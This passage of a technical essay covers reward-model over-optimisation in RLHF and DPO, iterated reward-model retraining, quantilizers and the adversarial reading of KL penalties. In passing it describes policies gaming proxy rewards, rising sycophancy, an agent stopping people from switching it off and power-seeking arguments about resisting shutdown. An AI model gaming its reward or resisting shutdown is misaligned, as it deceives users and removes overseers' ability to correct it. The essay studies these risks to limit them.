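Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that over-optimisation occurs even without a separate reward model to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same comparisons. They used GPT-4 to judge how often the models' summaries beat those in the dataset. As the training settings allowed more KL divergence,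 this win rate rose and then fell. Models with loose limits on KL divergence often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated most readily, while the largest showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO.

Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with about half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the data are stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than they are for this particular formula.

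The cause seems to be that the comparisons leave most of the policy undetermined. Suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C. One rater prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has seen C. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too. The trained policy could choose A and B half the time each, or it could choose C almost every time and A and B equally rarely, because the loss has no term for C. In standard RLHF, the policy would sample C during training, and the KL penalty would rise as the policy shifted towards it.

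Rafailov and colleagues checked this in a small artificial environment with a single preference between two sequences of actions. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data. Developers could easily miss such a shift, because in the main experiments neither the training loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs predicted the win rate well.

### Retraining the reward model between rounds

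If a reward model fails on unfamiliar responses, the obvious remedy is to train it on them. In iterated RLHF, developers train a reward model, optimise the policy against it, collect human comparisons of the new policy's responses, and repeat. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) lists Claude and Meta's Llama series among the systems that have used this approach.

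Gao and colleagues predicted its effect from their curve. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k, and each gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), the total gain is

d(α − β log d) + βd log k

The extra term grows slowly, with the second round adding 0.69βd and the fourth only 0.29βd. The calculation assumes that the coefficients stay the same from round to round and that each round starts from the policy the previous one produced.

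Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on small models, with a policy of 410 million parameters, proxies of 70 or 160 million, and a gold model of 7 billion. After one round, gold scores fell below zero at divergences above about 200 nats. When every round used fresh comparisons and restarted from the original fine-tuned policy, gold scores stayed positive by the fourth round even at high divergence. Most of the improvement came within the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

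The best results came from pooling the comparisons from all rounds. Part of that advantage came from having more data, but the gold scores also improved when the researchers kept the training set the same size. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was not clearly better than using the latest one.

Starting each round from the last policy, as Gao's calculation assumes, worked worst. A policy that had over-optimised in the early rounds did not recover, even though its reward model had improved, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, meaning that the policy no longer produced varied responses and so had little left to learn from. Starting partway between the old policy and its own starting point helped, but the worst runs still did not recover. Restarting is safer but discards what earlier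 policies had learned.

Retraining the reward model can also go wrong because the policy generates the training data. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) point out that standard training treats the current reward model as fixed, although every response may change the next reward model. They derive a correction to the reward that accounts for this effect. Suppose the reward model gives a response a score of 5 and its true value is 2. If the policy produces that response, retraining will lower its score, and perhaps the scores of similar responses, so the correction penalises it. Without the correction, the policy is trained towards the inflated score. Gauthier and colleagues argue that the resulting data can then reinforce the reward model's errors, which they call *alignment collapse*.

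In the experiments with small networks, collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true objective. This fits the intuition that honest labels should fix a reward model's errors if the model has enough capacity to learn from them. A language model with 1 billion parameters gave better-aligned responses with the correction than under standard iterated training. However, the corrected policy still optimises proxy reward, and the correction also favours any response that would make the next reward model give higher scores. The correction therefore helps only as long as the labels bring the reward model closer to the true objective.

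The reward model can also be retrained continuously. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated the reward model and a 9-billion-parameter policy after every 64 comparisons, and used the reward model's uncertainty to choose which responses to compare. This method matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000 comparisons while using fewer than 20,000. They also forecast a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons, but that figure is an extrapolation.

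Continuous updating did not remove the risk of collapse. The researchers report that earlier online methods improve for a while and then "tank". In their own method, the signal for each response is the predicted probability that it beats its rival, minus one half, so the likely loser gets a negative signal. Adding a small positive constant to every signal prevented the collapse. The collapse may happen because making likely losers less probable frees probability for responses that nobody has compared, as with response C in the DPO example.

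Developers can also look for a reward model's errors before policy training exposes them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to generate responses that fool a reward model, and added them to its training data. The retrained models were harder to exploit and gave better results in RLHF. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that policies trained against adversarially trained reward models drifted less from the reference policy, and that a language model acting as judge preferred their responses. Raising adversarial strength from medium to high tended to reduce the drift further, but made no significant difference to the judge's preferences.

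### Can a gold model stand in for people?

Nearly all these measurements use one model to judge another, which researchers usually justify by the difference in size. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is made much larger than the proxy because human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture. The size difference reproduces one part of the real problem, which is that the proxy is simpler than what it imitates.

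In these experiments the gold model's choices are correct by definition, so the setup does not reproduce the difference between what people choose and what they want. With real people, a proxy can learn the labels perfectly and still be wrong, because labellers reward answers that only look good. leogao wrote in his announcement that this mismatch plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty of giving an AI system the right objective.

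The responses that Gao and colleagues list for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" illustrate the problem. With n = 10, best-of-n selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With n = 30,000, it selected an answer about potholes damaging passing vehicles, which had a gold score of 0.55. The experiment therefore counts the pothole answer as an improvement, though most people would surely prefer "A sponge". One riddle proves little about averages.

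Adding noise to the labels does not close this gap. In the noisy experiments of Aouad and colleagues, about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's true ranking, but the errors were random, so more data averaged them out. More data would not average out a liking for flattery that labellers share. Had OpenAI tested its April 2025 update with a gold model trained on thumbs-up ratings, the test might well have scored the growing sycophancy as an improvement. The same doubt applies to the results of Asghari and colleagues, because a single reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro both supplied the comparisons and judged the winner.

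The gold model may also be unreliable under heavy optimisation, where its accuracy matters most, because heavy optimisation produces strange responses and the gold model is itself a network trained on ordinary ones. If it shares some of the proxy's errors, it will overrate the same responses and hide part of the decline. Gao and colleagues mention correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not transfer. Using different model families, as Aouad and colleagues did with a Llama-based gold model and Qwen proxies, probably reduces this risk.

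The rise and fall looks robust, since it appears with gold models of very different sizes and with GPT-4 as the judge. The position of the peak is less certain, because a gold model that shares its labellers' weaknesses will keep rewarding the policy after the responses have started to get worse for people. The real peak therefore probably comes earlier than the measured one.

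## Why does choosing at random among good actions limit the damage?

An agent that picks at random from the better-scoring actions of a trusted policy can do only limited damage, however wrong the proxy is. The proof takes only a few lines, and the limit holds even when designers cannot tell where the true objective peaks. Always taking the highest-scoring action gives no such limit, because that may be the action the proxy misjudges most.

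### Satisficing

The simplest way to make an agent less extreme is *satisficing*, which means accepting any action whose proxy score reaches a threshold. A satisficing trading agent might aim to earn £10,000 a month instead of as much as possible. If an ordinary plan reaches the target, the agent has no reason to prefer a plan that crashes the market and earns £10 million.

It has no reason to avoid the second plan either, because both plans clear the threshold and the rule gives no way to choose between them. *New paper*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, discusses the obvious objection that a satisficer might build a maximiser. A program that earns as much as it can will almost certainly earn £10,000, so writing and running one is an acceptable action. A modest target does not guarantee modest methods in other respects either. For example,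 an agent that wants to be very sure of making a million paperclips may stop people from switching it off.

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, proposed a version of satisficing that does settle how to choose among the acceptable actions.

### The quantilizer

A *q-quantilizer* ranks actions by their proxy scores, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the reference policy's probability, and picks one at random in proportion to the reference probabilities. A thousand small variations on a dangerous plan therefore take up very little of that fraction if the reference policy hardly ever produces any of them. If including all of the last action's probability would take the total above q, the quantilizer keeps only as much of it as fits.

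In the following example, the reference policy chooses among four actions. The last row covers the case where action D does 20 points of harm that the proxy does not count.

| | Proxy score | Reference policy | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 1 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Action B | 2 | 45% | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Action C | 3 | 4% | 8% | 40% | 0% |
| Action D | 10 | 1% | 2% | 10% | 100% |
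| Average proxy score | | 1.62 | 2.24 | 3.20 | 10.00 |
| Average true value | | 1.42 | 1.84 | 1.20 | −10.00 |

The quantilizer is the reference policy when q = 1 and behaves like a maximiser when q = 0.01, because D alone fills the top 1%. As q falls, the true value rises and then drops, which is the usual pattern of over-optimisation.

### The limit on hidden cost

Let the *hidden cost* c(a) of an action be the amount by which the proxy overstates its true value, and assume for now that this is never negative. The quantilizer divides the reference probability of each action it keeps by q, gives the action at the cut-off no more than that, and gives all other actions zero. Writing Q for the quantilizer's probabilities, this means that for every action

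Q(a) ≤ π₀(a) / q

Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

average hidden cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × average hidden cost under π₀

If the reference policy causes some disaster once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes it at most once in ten thousand.

The proof does not use the proxy, so the bound holds even if the proxy gives its highest scores to the most harmful actions. Harm usually rises by less than in this worst case. If hidden cost is unrelated to the proxy score, selecting high-scoring actions does not increase that cost.

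Designers can also use the bound to choose q. If the reference policy's average hidden cost is at most k, the quantilizer's average true value is at least its average proxy score minus k/q. In the example, k is 0.2, and the best guarantee, 1.84, comes at q = 0.5. Halving q doubles k/q, so a smaller q improves the guarantee only if the average proxy score rises by more than k/q does. If even the best guarantee is worse than doing nothing, the agent should do nothing.

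MIRI uses the same reasoning to answer the objection to satisficing, which is that building a maximiser is an excellent way to clear a threshold. A quantilizer will seldom build one if the reference policy hardly ever does.

### Why no other policy does better

Taylor also proved that the q-quantilizer has the highest average proxy score of any policy whose average hidden cost is guaranteed to be at most 1/q times that of the reference policy, whatever the hidden costs are.

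Suppose an adversary chooses the hidden costs after seeing the policy. If the policy makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the reference policy does, the adversary can put all the hidden cost on that action. The policy's average cost is then more than 1/q times the reference policy's. To rule this out for every adversary, a policy must keep each action's probability at or below π₀(a)/q. The quantilizer is the policy that scores highest under these caps. It gives the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then does the same for the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one.

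The argument counts against any method that always picks one action, even one that weighs the proxy score against how typical the action is. If the reference policy spreads its choices evenly over a million actions, always taking the same one multiplies its probability by a million, and the adversary needs to make only that action harmful. If the action has zero probability under the reference policy, the possible harm has no limit.

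Some readers of Taylor's work have asked why a quantilizer doesn't also discard the very top of the ranking, where the worst errors are likely to be. Doing so would lower the proxy score without improving the guarantee. In the example, discarding D would remove all the harm, but an adversary who knew that D would be discarded would put the harm on C instead. Discarding the top makes sense only if designers have evidence that errors gather there, which Taylor's theorem does not assume.

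Assuming that an adversary chooses the hidden costs is a pessimistic way to model how a proxy goes wrong. A Bayesian would instead assign probabilities to different hidden costs and maximise the expected true value. *Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment* objects that this only replaces the problem of specifying the objective correctly with that of specifying the designers' uncertainty correctly. The optimiser's curse also makes the pessimism seem less excessive, because selecting for high proxy scores tends to favour actions whose value the proxy overestimates.

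### When imitation or maximisation is better

Any guarantee needs some assumption about how the proxy can be wrong. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove this for agents that observe a reward between 0 and 1 in each state, which may differ from the true reward. Every environment has a twin in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r, and in which the errors differ so that the agent observes exactly the same rewards. The agent must behave identically in both, so its average true reward per step is as far above one half in one environment as it is below one half in the other. Any policy's worst-case shortfall, compared with the best policy for its environment, is therefore at least half that of the worst possible policy. For example, a household robot that gets maximum reward in the shower cannot tell whether the shower has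 short-circuited its sensor or whether its rewards everywhere else are wrong.

Everitt and colleagues assume that only a limited number of states have corrupted rewards, and conclude that quantilizing can help when states with high rewards greatly outnumber the corrupted ones. If a thousand states have high rewards and at most ten of them are corrupted, an agent that picks one of the thousand uniformly at random lands in a corrupted state at most 1% of the time. A maximiser might go to a corrupted state every time.

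*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gets the missing information from human demonstrations. It defines a *robust reward problem*, in which an action's true value is its proxy score plus an unknown implicit reward, which is negative when the proxy overrates the action. The demonstrations supply the reference policy, and the implicit reward lowers their value by at most k on average. The idea is that teachers' behaviour must show anything their instructions leave out. The best strategy depends on how far above or below zero the implicit reward can go.

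If the implicit reward has an upper limit but no lower one, actions can be far worse than the proxy indicates but not far better. Quantilizing then gives the best guarantee, for some value of q. Taylor's original case has an upper limit of zero. If actions can instead be up to c points better than their proxy scores, the guarantee is c(1 − q)/q lower than in Taylor's case, because hidden gains in the demonstrations can mask hidden losses. In the four-action example, allowing hidden gains of one point lowers the guarantee at q = 0.5 from 1.84 to 0.84. Imitating the demonstrations, which is quantilizing with q = 1, still guarantees 1.42, so it becomes the best choice.

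If the implicit reward has a lower limit but no upper limit, either maximising the proxy or imitating gives the best guarantee. When hidden losses cannot exceed 5 points, always choosing D guarantees 5 points, compared with 1.42 for imitation. When losses can reach 20 points, always choosing D guarantees only −10, so imitation is better. Intermediate values of q never beat the better of the two, because an adversary can assign the maximum loss to the actions the quantilizer favours and offset it in the demonstrations with a large gain on an action the quantilizer avoids.

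If the implicit reward is unbounded above and below, only exact imitation has any guarantee. Suppose D has a hidden loss of 1,000,000 and A a hidden gain of 20,000. In the demonstrations, D occurs 1% of the time and A half the time, so the two cancel on average. The quantilizer with q = 0.5 doubles the probability of D and never chooses A, so it loses 20,000 on average.

The last case is a problem for ambitious uses of quantilizers. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers perform poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. A routine decision could have enormous long-term consequences, good or bad, that no demonstrator foresaw. People's good and bad effects may roughly cancel, but a quantilizer could keep the bad effects and lose the good ones. Taylor's assumption is more plausible for a contained task in which the main danger is a strange shortcut.

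Carey also tested the method on three simulated tasks with flawed proxies. In Mountain Car, the goal was to drive to a finish line, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot had to travel forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's score, which a player can raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The true objective penalised this. For each task, Carey trained networks to imitate only the demonstrations with the highest proxy scores, with q as low as 0.01. He compared them with networks that imitated all the demonstrations and with reinforcement learning agents that maximised the proxy.

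The maximising agents exploited the proxy in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed them on the true objective. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than the imitator, but quantilizers with larger q gained little. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, so the abstract's claim that quantilization beats the baselines is too strong.

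Video Pinball was the only task in which the theory gave a guarantee, because its implicit reward could never be positive. The theorem concerns the worst case and an exact quantilizer, so the disappointing result does not contradict it. Carey points out that his networks only approximated a quantilizer and were trained on only a sample of the reference policy. For Video Pinball, the sample was 380 games, so the top 1% was about four games, too few for a network to learn much from.

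### Best-of-n has a cap, but the KL penalty may not

Best-of-n can return a response only if it is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its chance in a single draw. Best-of-n therefore makes no response more than n times as likely as it is under the reference policy. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same cap, and the bound on hidden cost follows in the same way. With n = 60,000, the largest value in Gao's experiments, the probability of a harmful response could rise from one in a million to as much as 6%.

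Under the same cap, the quantilizer scores slightly higher than best-of-100 sampling, as Taylor's theorem implies. The best of 100 draws outranks 99.0% of the reference policy's responses on average, while a response from a quantilizer with q = 0.01 outranks 99.5%. But the quantilizer also has a larger KL divergence from the reference policy, 4.6 nats compared with 3.6.

An agent can also get a quantilizer's guarantee by sampling. It could draw 1,000 responses from the reference policy, keep the ten with the highest scores and return one of the ten at random. Each draw then has at most a one-in-ten chance of being returned, so no response becomes more than 1,000/10 = 100 times as likely as under the reference policy. The designers do not need to know any of the reference probabilities.

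For the KL-regularised policy, the corresponding factor is exp(β × reward)/Z, so the cap depends on the proxy's maximum reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 5, then with β = 2.2 no response becomes more than about 60,000 times as likely. If rewards can reach 10, the limit rises to 3.6 billion. There is no limit if the proxy has no maximum reward.

Suppose a harmful response has a reference probability of one in a million and all other responses score 0. If the proxy wrongly gives the harmful response 5 points, the KL-regularised policy with β = 2.2 produces it about 6% of the time, and if the error is 10 points, more than 99.9% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 produces it 0.01% of the time in both cases, because it uses only the ranking of responses and the harmful response ranks first in both.

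A small KL divergence does not cap how much more likely a policy can make an action, either. A policy could take an action with a reference probability of 10⁻²⁰ one time in ten and otherwise copy the reference policy. It would make that action 10¹⁹ times as likely, but its KL divergence would be only 4.3 nats, less than the 4.6 nats of the quantilizer with q = 0.01.

### Repeated choices

The cap applies to a single choice, and if an agent quantilizes each choice separately, the caps multiply. With five choices at q = 0.01, a particular sequence of actions can become up to 100⁵, or ten billion, times as likely as under the reference policy, so the guarantee offers no useful protection if the danger lies in the sequence as a whole.

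Suppose a trading agent buys or sells one share every minute, and the reference policy does each half the time. Another computer records every purchase as a 0 and every sale as a 1, and after a million trades it runs the record as a program. No trade is more than twice as likely as under the reference policy, yet the agent could write any program, including a destructive one. The example is contrived, but a language model also writes its answers one small piece at a time, so quantilizing each word would give very little protection against a harmful answer.

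The obvious remedy is to quantilize once, over the whole sequence. Suppose an agent picks two numbers between 0 and 1 and its score is their sum, while the reference policy picks both uniformly at random. If the agent quantilizes each number separately with q = 0.125, both will be above 0.875. The average score is 1.875, and hidden harm can rise 64-fold. If it quantilizes the pair with the same q, it picks at random among pairs that add up to at least 1.5. The average score drops to about 1.67, but hidden harm can rise at most eightfold.

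An overall guarantee gives up more of the possible gain per choice as the number of choices grows. If the scores of a thousand independent choices follow the same normal distribution, picking at random from the top 1% for each choice gains 2.7 standard deviations per choice, but picking from the top 1% of complete sequences gains only 0.08. A long-running agent with a meaningful overall guarantee would therefore hardly improve on its reference policy.

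Separate quantilizing is acceptable if the total harm is the sum of the harms from individual choices. Each choice's harm then rises by at most a factor of 1/q, so the total does too. In a known environment with a finite number of states, an algorithm can efficiently compute the best policy under this assumption. The assumption doesn't cover cases like the trading example, and nobody has found a general condition that permits separate quantilizing while excluding such cases.

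### How much depends on the reference policy

A quantilizer can multiply the reference policy's expected harm by at most 1/q, so the strength of the guarantee depends on how harmful the reference policy is. If the reference policy causes a disaster in 1% of its decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may cause one every time. Rare disasters are hard to rule out by testing. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, designers would have to observe about three million decisions without a disaster.

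Randomness alone gives no protection. In Marklund and colleagues' example, an agent chose at random among top-scoring outcomes but reached a safe one only 8% of the time. If the agent had instead quantilized over arbitrary policies, of which 90% were safe, the chance of an unsafe outcome could not have exceeded 20% at q = 0.5. At q = 0.1 or less, however, the bound would not have ruled out certain failure.

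The natural reference policy is a model trained to imitate people. Adam Jermyn, in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), considers how to get more capable behaviour from it. Designers can lower q, which weakens the guarantee. They can also ask the model to imitate unusually capable people, but then the guarantee is no longer relative to ordinary human behaviour. Jermyn adds that this also makes the model more likely to imitate a deceptive agent that only appears to be a capable and well-meaning person. One reply is that quantilizers offer a safer alternative to maximising when the reference policy is already trustworthy and a little selection is enough, and were never supposed to make an unsafe model safe.

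Critics have also argued that a quantilizer differs little from a maximiser with a restricted output, because picking from the top 2⁻ⁿ of strategies achieves about as much as choosing the best strategy that fits into n bits. A few bits can be dangerous if they are enough to specify a powerful program and the means to run it. But the equivalence assumes a reference policy that favours short descriptions, such as one that picks computer programs at random. That policy might give a substantial probability to a short program that seizes control of a network. A policy based on human behaviour would make such a program very unlikely, and the cap would keep it unlikely.

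Alex Turner has made a related argument about power-seeking by counting outcomes, which he extends from maximisers to satisficers and quantilizers. Suppose an agent can reach only one outcome if it lets people shut it down, but 99 if it keeps running. If the rewards are shuffled among the hundred outcomes, the best outcome requires the agent to keep running in 99% of cases. The same should hold for most agents that choose by expected reward, including those that stop short of the maximum.

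How strongly the counting argument applies to quantilizers again depends on the reference policy. A reference policy that picks evenly among the hundred outcomes already avoids shutdown 99% of the time, so a quantilizer based on it probably will too. If the reference policy accepts shutdown 99.9% of the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 resists at most 1% of the time, whatever the rewards are. The counting argument is a good reason to distrust quantilizers with arbitrary reference policies, but the limit set by the reference policy and q still holds.

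### Building a quantilizer

The LessWrong entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Carey's experiments show that approximate versions can be trained on small tasks. For language models, RLHF already supplies the two parts the sampling method needs, a reference policy and a reward model.

Reaching the top fraction q takes about 1/q samples per decision, so stronger selection requires more computation. As with best-of-n, ten times as many samples add only a little more selection. Jermyn concludes that quantilizing probably cannot compete with training larger models for longer.

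A very small q would require a method that searches for good actions directly instead of sampling until they appear. Training such a method is hard because nobody can observe the costs it is meant to limit. One proposal is to train two networks against each other. The first chooses actions, and the second generates cost functions under which the reference policy rarely incurs costs but the first network often does. The first network would then be safe only against costs that the second could learn to represent.

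An option that uses less computation per decision is to run the sampling method many times and train a new network to imitate the selected actions. The new network needs only one draw per decision, but it no longer has an exact cap on how much more likely an action can be than under the reference policy. If it gives even a small probability to an action that the reference policy would never take, the bound on hidden harm fails.

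## Why is a penalty on deviation equivalent to an adversary who alters the reward?

A quantilizer limits how much more likely any action can become. A KL penalty sets no fixed limit, but it gives a different guarantee. Maximising the proxy reward minus a KL penalty gives the same policy as maximising reward against an imaginary adversary who sees the policy and then alters the rewards within a limited budget. The budget determines which errors in the proxy the penalty protects against.

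### An agent that pays for information

Researchers also use the regularised objective to describe people and animals that have too little time to find the best option. An antelope that compared every escape route before running would be caught before it finished. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, model an agent that starts from a prior policy, its habits before it has considered the options, and incurs a penalty for moving away from it.

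The penalty for narrowing a range of possibilities to one part of it follows from three assumptions. The penalty depends only on the part's probability p, it is larger for less probable parts, and narrowing in two stages incurs the same total penalty as narrowing all at once. Since probabilities multiply across the stages while penalties add, the penalty must be a logarithm, −(1/β) log p. The same formula applies to a gas molecule in a box. Pushing the molecule into a quarter of the box at constant temperature takes twice as much work as pushing it into half.

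With these costs, the agent maximises its expected utility minus (1/β) KL(π ‖ π₀), a quantity known as the *free energy*. This is the regularised objective from RLHF, with the prior as the reference policy and utility as the proxy reward, so it has the same solution. Its highest possible value is

V = (1/β) log Σ π₀(y) exp(β r(y))

Economists call a value like V a certainty equivalent, meaning the sure payment that is worth as much to the agent as the chance to choose. For two equally likely actions with rewards of 1 and 0, V is 0.73 at β = 2.2. As β grows, V approaches 1, because an agent with unlimited resources always finds the better action. As β shrinks to zero, V approaches 0.5, because the agent then follows its prior. Ortega and Braun also allow negative values of β, which describe a hostile environment. At β = −2.2, V is 0.27.

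The agent does not have to calculate any of this. If it did, it would face a harder problem than an agent with no limits, which only has to find the maximum. Ortega and Braun suggest that the agent searches at random until its resources run out, and that an observer can then describe its choices as if it had weighed utility against information. They compare this with best-of-n, where n corresponds to β, and prove that the difference between the two methods shrinks exponentially as β and n grow together. But both methods end up choosing the best option almost every time, so they would converge even if they were otherwise very different. At moderate values of n and β they can differ a lot, since best-of-n always has a cap and the KL-regularised policy may not.

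The free-energy model explains why an agent with limited resources would stay close to its habits. AI developers, however, usually use a KL penalty because they do not fully trust the proxy.

### From the penalty to the adversary

*An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014) showed that the free energy also describes a game against an adversary. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) derived exactly which changes to the reward the adversary can make.

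Let Δ(y) be the amount that the adversary subtracts from the reward of response y. A negative Δ(y) raises the reward. The derivation starts by writing the KL penalty as a maximum over all possible choices of Δ:

(1/β) KL(π ‖ π₀) = max { Σ π(y) Δ(y) − (1/β) [Σ π₀(y) exp(β Δ(y)) − 1] }

To check this, differentiate the expression in curly brackets with respect to Δ(y). The result is π(y) − π₀(y) exp(β Δ(y)), which is zero when

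Δ\*(y) = (1/β) log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

The expression is concave in Δ, so Δ\* maximises it. At Δ\*, each term π₀(y) exp(β Δ\*(y)) equals π(y). These terms add up to one, so the square bracket is zero. The remaining term is the average of Δ\* under the policy, which is the KL penalty.

Next, substitute this into the regularised objective. Subtracting a maximum is the same as adding a minimum with the signs reversed, so

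E[r(y)] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π₀) = min { Σ π(y) [r(y) − Δ(y)] + (1/β) [Σ π₀(y) exp(β Δ(y)) − 1] }

The adversary tries to make the policy's altered reward, r − Δ, as low as possible, but is itself penalised by an amount that grows exponentially with Δ.

Finally, a fixed budget can replace the price. Suppose the adversary may choose any Δ that satisfies

Σ π₀(y) exp(β Δ(y)) ≤ 1

For any such Δ, the expression in curly brackets is the average altered reward plus a term that is zero or negative. The average altered reward is therefore at least as large as that expression, and so at least as large as the regularised objective. The adversary can lower it to exactly that level by choosing Δ\*, which uses up the budget. The regularised objective is thus the lowest average reward that the policy can receive from an adversary with this budget. This holds for every policy, so the policy that maximises the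 regularised objective also maximises this lowest average reward.

Ortega and Lee leave the factor 1/β out of the adversary's penalty, which shifts that penalty by a constant and does not affect the policy. They also apply the method to other penalties on the policy. If the policy has no penalty, the adversary cannot change the reward, which fits the idea that plain maximisation treats the reward as completely reliable. In portfolio theory, an investor subtracts a quadratic measure of risk from the expected return, and the matching adversary has a quadratic penalty on its changes to the reward. Choosing a penalty on the policy therefore amounts to making an assumption about how the reward might be wrong.

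### What the budget allows

The *robust set* contains every altered reward r − Δ that fits the budget. The original reward is in the set, because the average of exp(βΔ) is exactly 1 when Δ is zero everywhere. To lower the reward of one response, the adversary has to raise the reward of another.

Larger reductions use exponentially more of the adversary's budget, but the same reduction uses less when the reference policy rarely gives the response. Suppose β = 2.2 and the reference policy gives a certain response once in a million times. Taking 5 points from that response uses only about 6% of the budget, and the adversary can make up for it by raising all other rewards by 0.03 points. However much the adversary raises the other rewards, it can never take more than (1/β) log(1/π₀(y)) from a response, which is 6.3 points for this response and 0.32 points for one with a reference probability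 of one half. A KL penalty therefore protects most against mistaken high scores for responses that the reference policy seldom gives.

The budget also prevents the adversary from lowering the reference policy's average reward. If Δ were positive on average under the reference policy, the average of exp(βΔ) would exceed 1, because the exponential function curves upwards.

Quantilizers protect against a different adversary from the KL penalty's. Taylor's guarantee limits the plain average of the hidden cost under the reference policy, whereas the KL guarantee limits an exponential average. Suppose a response with a reference probability of one in a million does 20 points of hidden harm. This adds only 0.00002 to the plain average, so with a quantilizer at q = 0.01, the expected loss from it is at most 0.002 points. At β = 2.2, the same harm adds about 10 trillion to the exponential average,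 which the KL guarantee requires to be at most 1. Taylor also assumed that the proxy never understates the true value. If such a proxy overstates some responses, the true reward is outside the KL robust set, however small the errors are.

### The worst case leaves nothing to choose

The worst-case adversary subtracts Δ\*(y) = (1/β) log [π(y)/π₀(y)] from the reward, so it lowers the reward most for the responses whose probability training has increased by the largest factor. Trainers already calculate these log ratios, and dividing them by β gives the reductions in reward that the policy is protected against.

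The best policy under the regularised objective has a log ratio of β(r(y) − V), so Δ\*(y) = r(y) − V, and every response has an altered reward of exactly V. Ortega and Lee call this *indifference* and relate it to a well-known property of Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. If a player in an equilibrium chooses at random between two actions, the two must be equally good for that player, who would otherwise do better to drop the worse one.

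Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the robust set with two actions, A and B, whose rewards are 1.1 and 0.8. The reference policy chooses each action half the time. At β = 1, the best regularised policy chooses A with probability 0.574 and B with probability 0.426. The adversary lowers A's reward by 0.139 and raises B's by 0.161, making both rewards 0.961.

The table compares this policy with two others under several changes to the rewards, all of which fit the budget.

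| Change to A | Change to B | Regularised policy | Always A | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.972 | 1.100 | 0.950 |
| −0.139 | +0.161 | 0.961 | 0.961 | 0.961 |
| −0.300 | +0.431 | 0.983 | 0.800 | 1.015 |
| −0.500 | +1.046 | 1.130 | 0.600 | 1.223 |
| +0.200 | −0.167 | 1.016 | 1.300 | 0.967 |

The regularised policy earns at least 0.961 whatever the adversary does within its budget. The reference policy can earn as little as 0.950, and always choosing A can earn as little as 0.41. Regularisation makes a policy robust in the sense that no other policy has as high a minimum.

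The protection depends on β. At β = 10, the policy chooses A 95% of the time, and the worst-case change lowers A's reward by only 0.064, close to the 0.069 maximum that the budget allows. At β = 0.1, the policy is close to even odds, and the worst-case change lowers A's reward by only 0.149, although the budget allows up to 6.9. To lower A's reward further, the adversary would have to raise B's by even more, and the policy chooses B almost half the time. The extra protection reduces the guaranteed value from 1.036 at β = 10 to 0.951 at β = 0.1.

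### Regularised and robust decision processes

The equivalence also holds for agents that make a series of decisions. These are usually modelled as a Markov decision process, in which each action earns a reward and affects which state comes next. In Brekelmans and colleagues' analysis, the adversary has a separate budget in each state. Against the best policy, it subtracts each action's *advantage* from its reward. The advantage is the long-run value of the action minus the value of the state.

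In one experiment, an agent learned to move through a small grid where reaching a goal earned 5 points and stepping into water lost 1. In the square next to the goal, the worst-case adversary lowered the reward for moving to the goal and raised the reward for moving towards the water. A stronger penalty protected the agent against larger changes of this kind but lowered its regularised value.

*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves a more general result. Any objective that is a concave function of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action is equivalent to a problem in which an adversary chooses the reward. Such objectives include imitating an expert and exploring without any reward. If the objective is a reward minus a penalty, the adversary incurs a penalty of its own for departing from that reward.

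They also prove that the best regularised policy is optimal for the worst-case reward, a result they describe as "particularly striking". It is less reassuring than it sounds, because with the entropy penalties in common use, every policy is optimal for that reward. They show that, under these penalties, the worst-case reward for an action equals the value of the current state minus the discounted expected value of the next one. When these rewards are added up along a path, the value of every state after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the starting state's value remains. Every policy, including the reference policy, therefore earns the same total.

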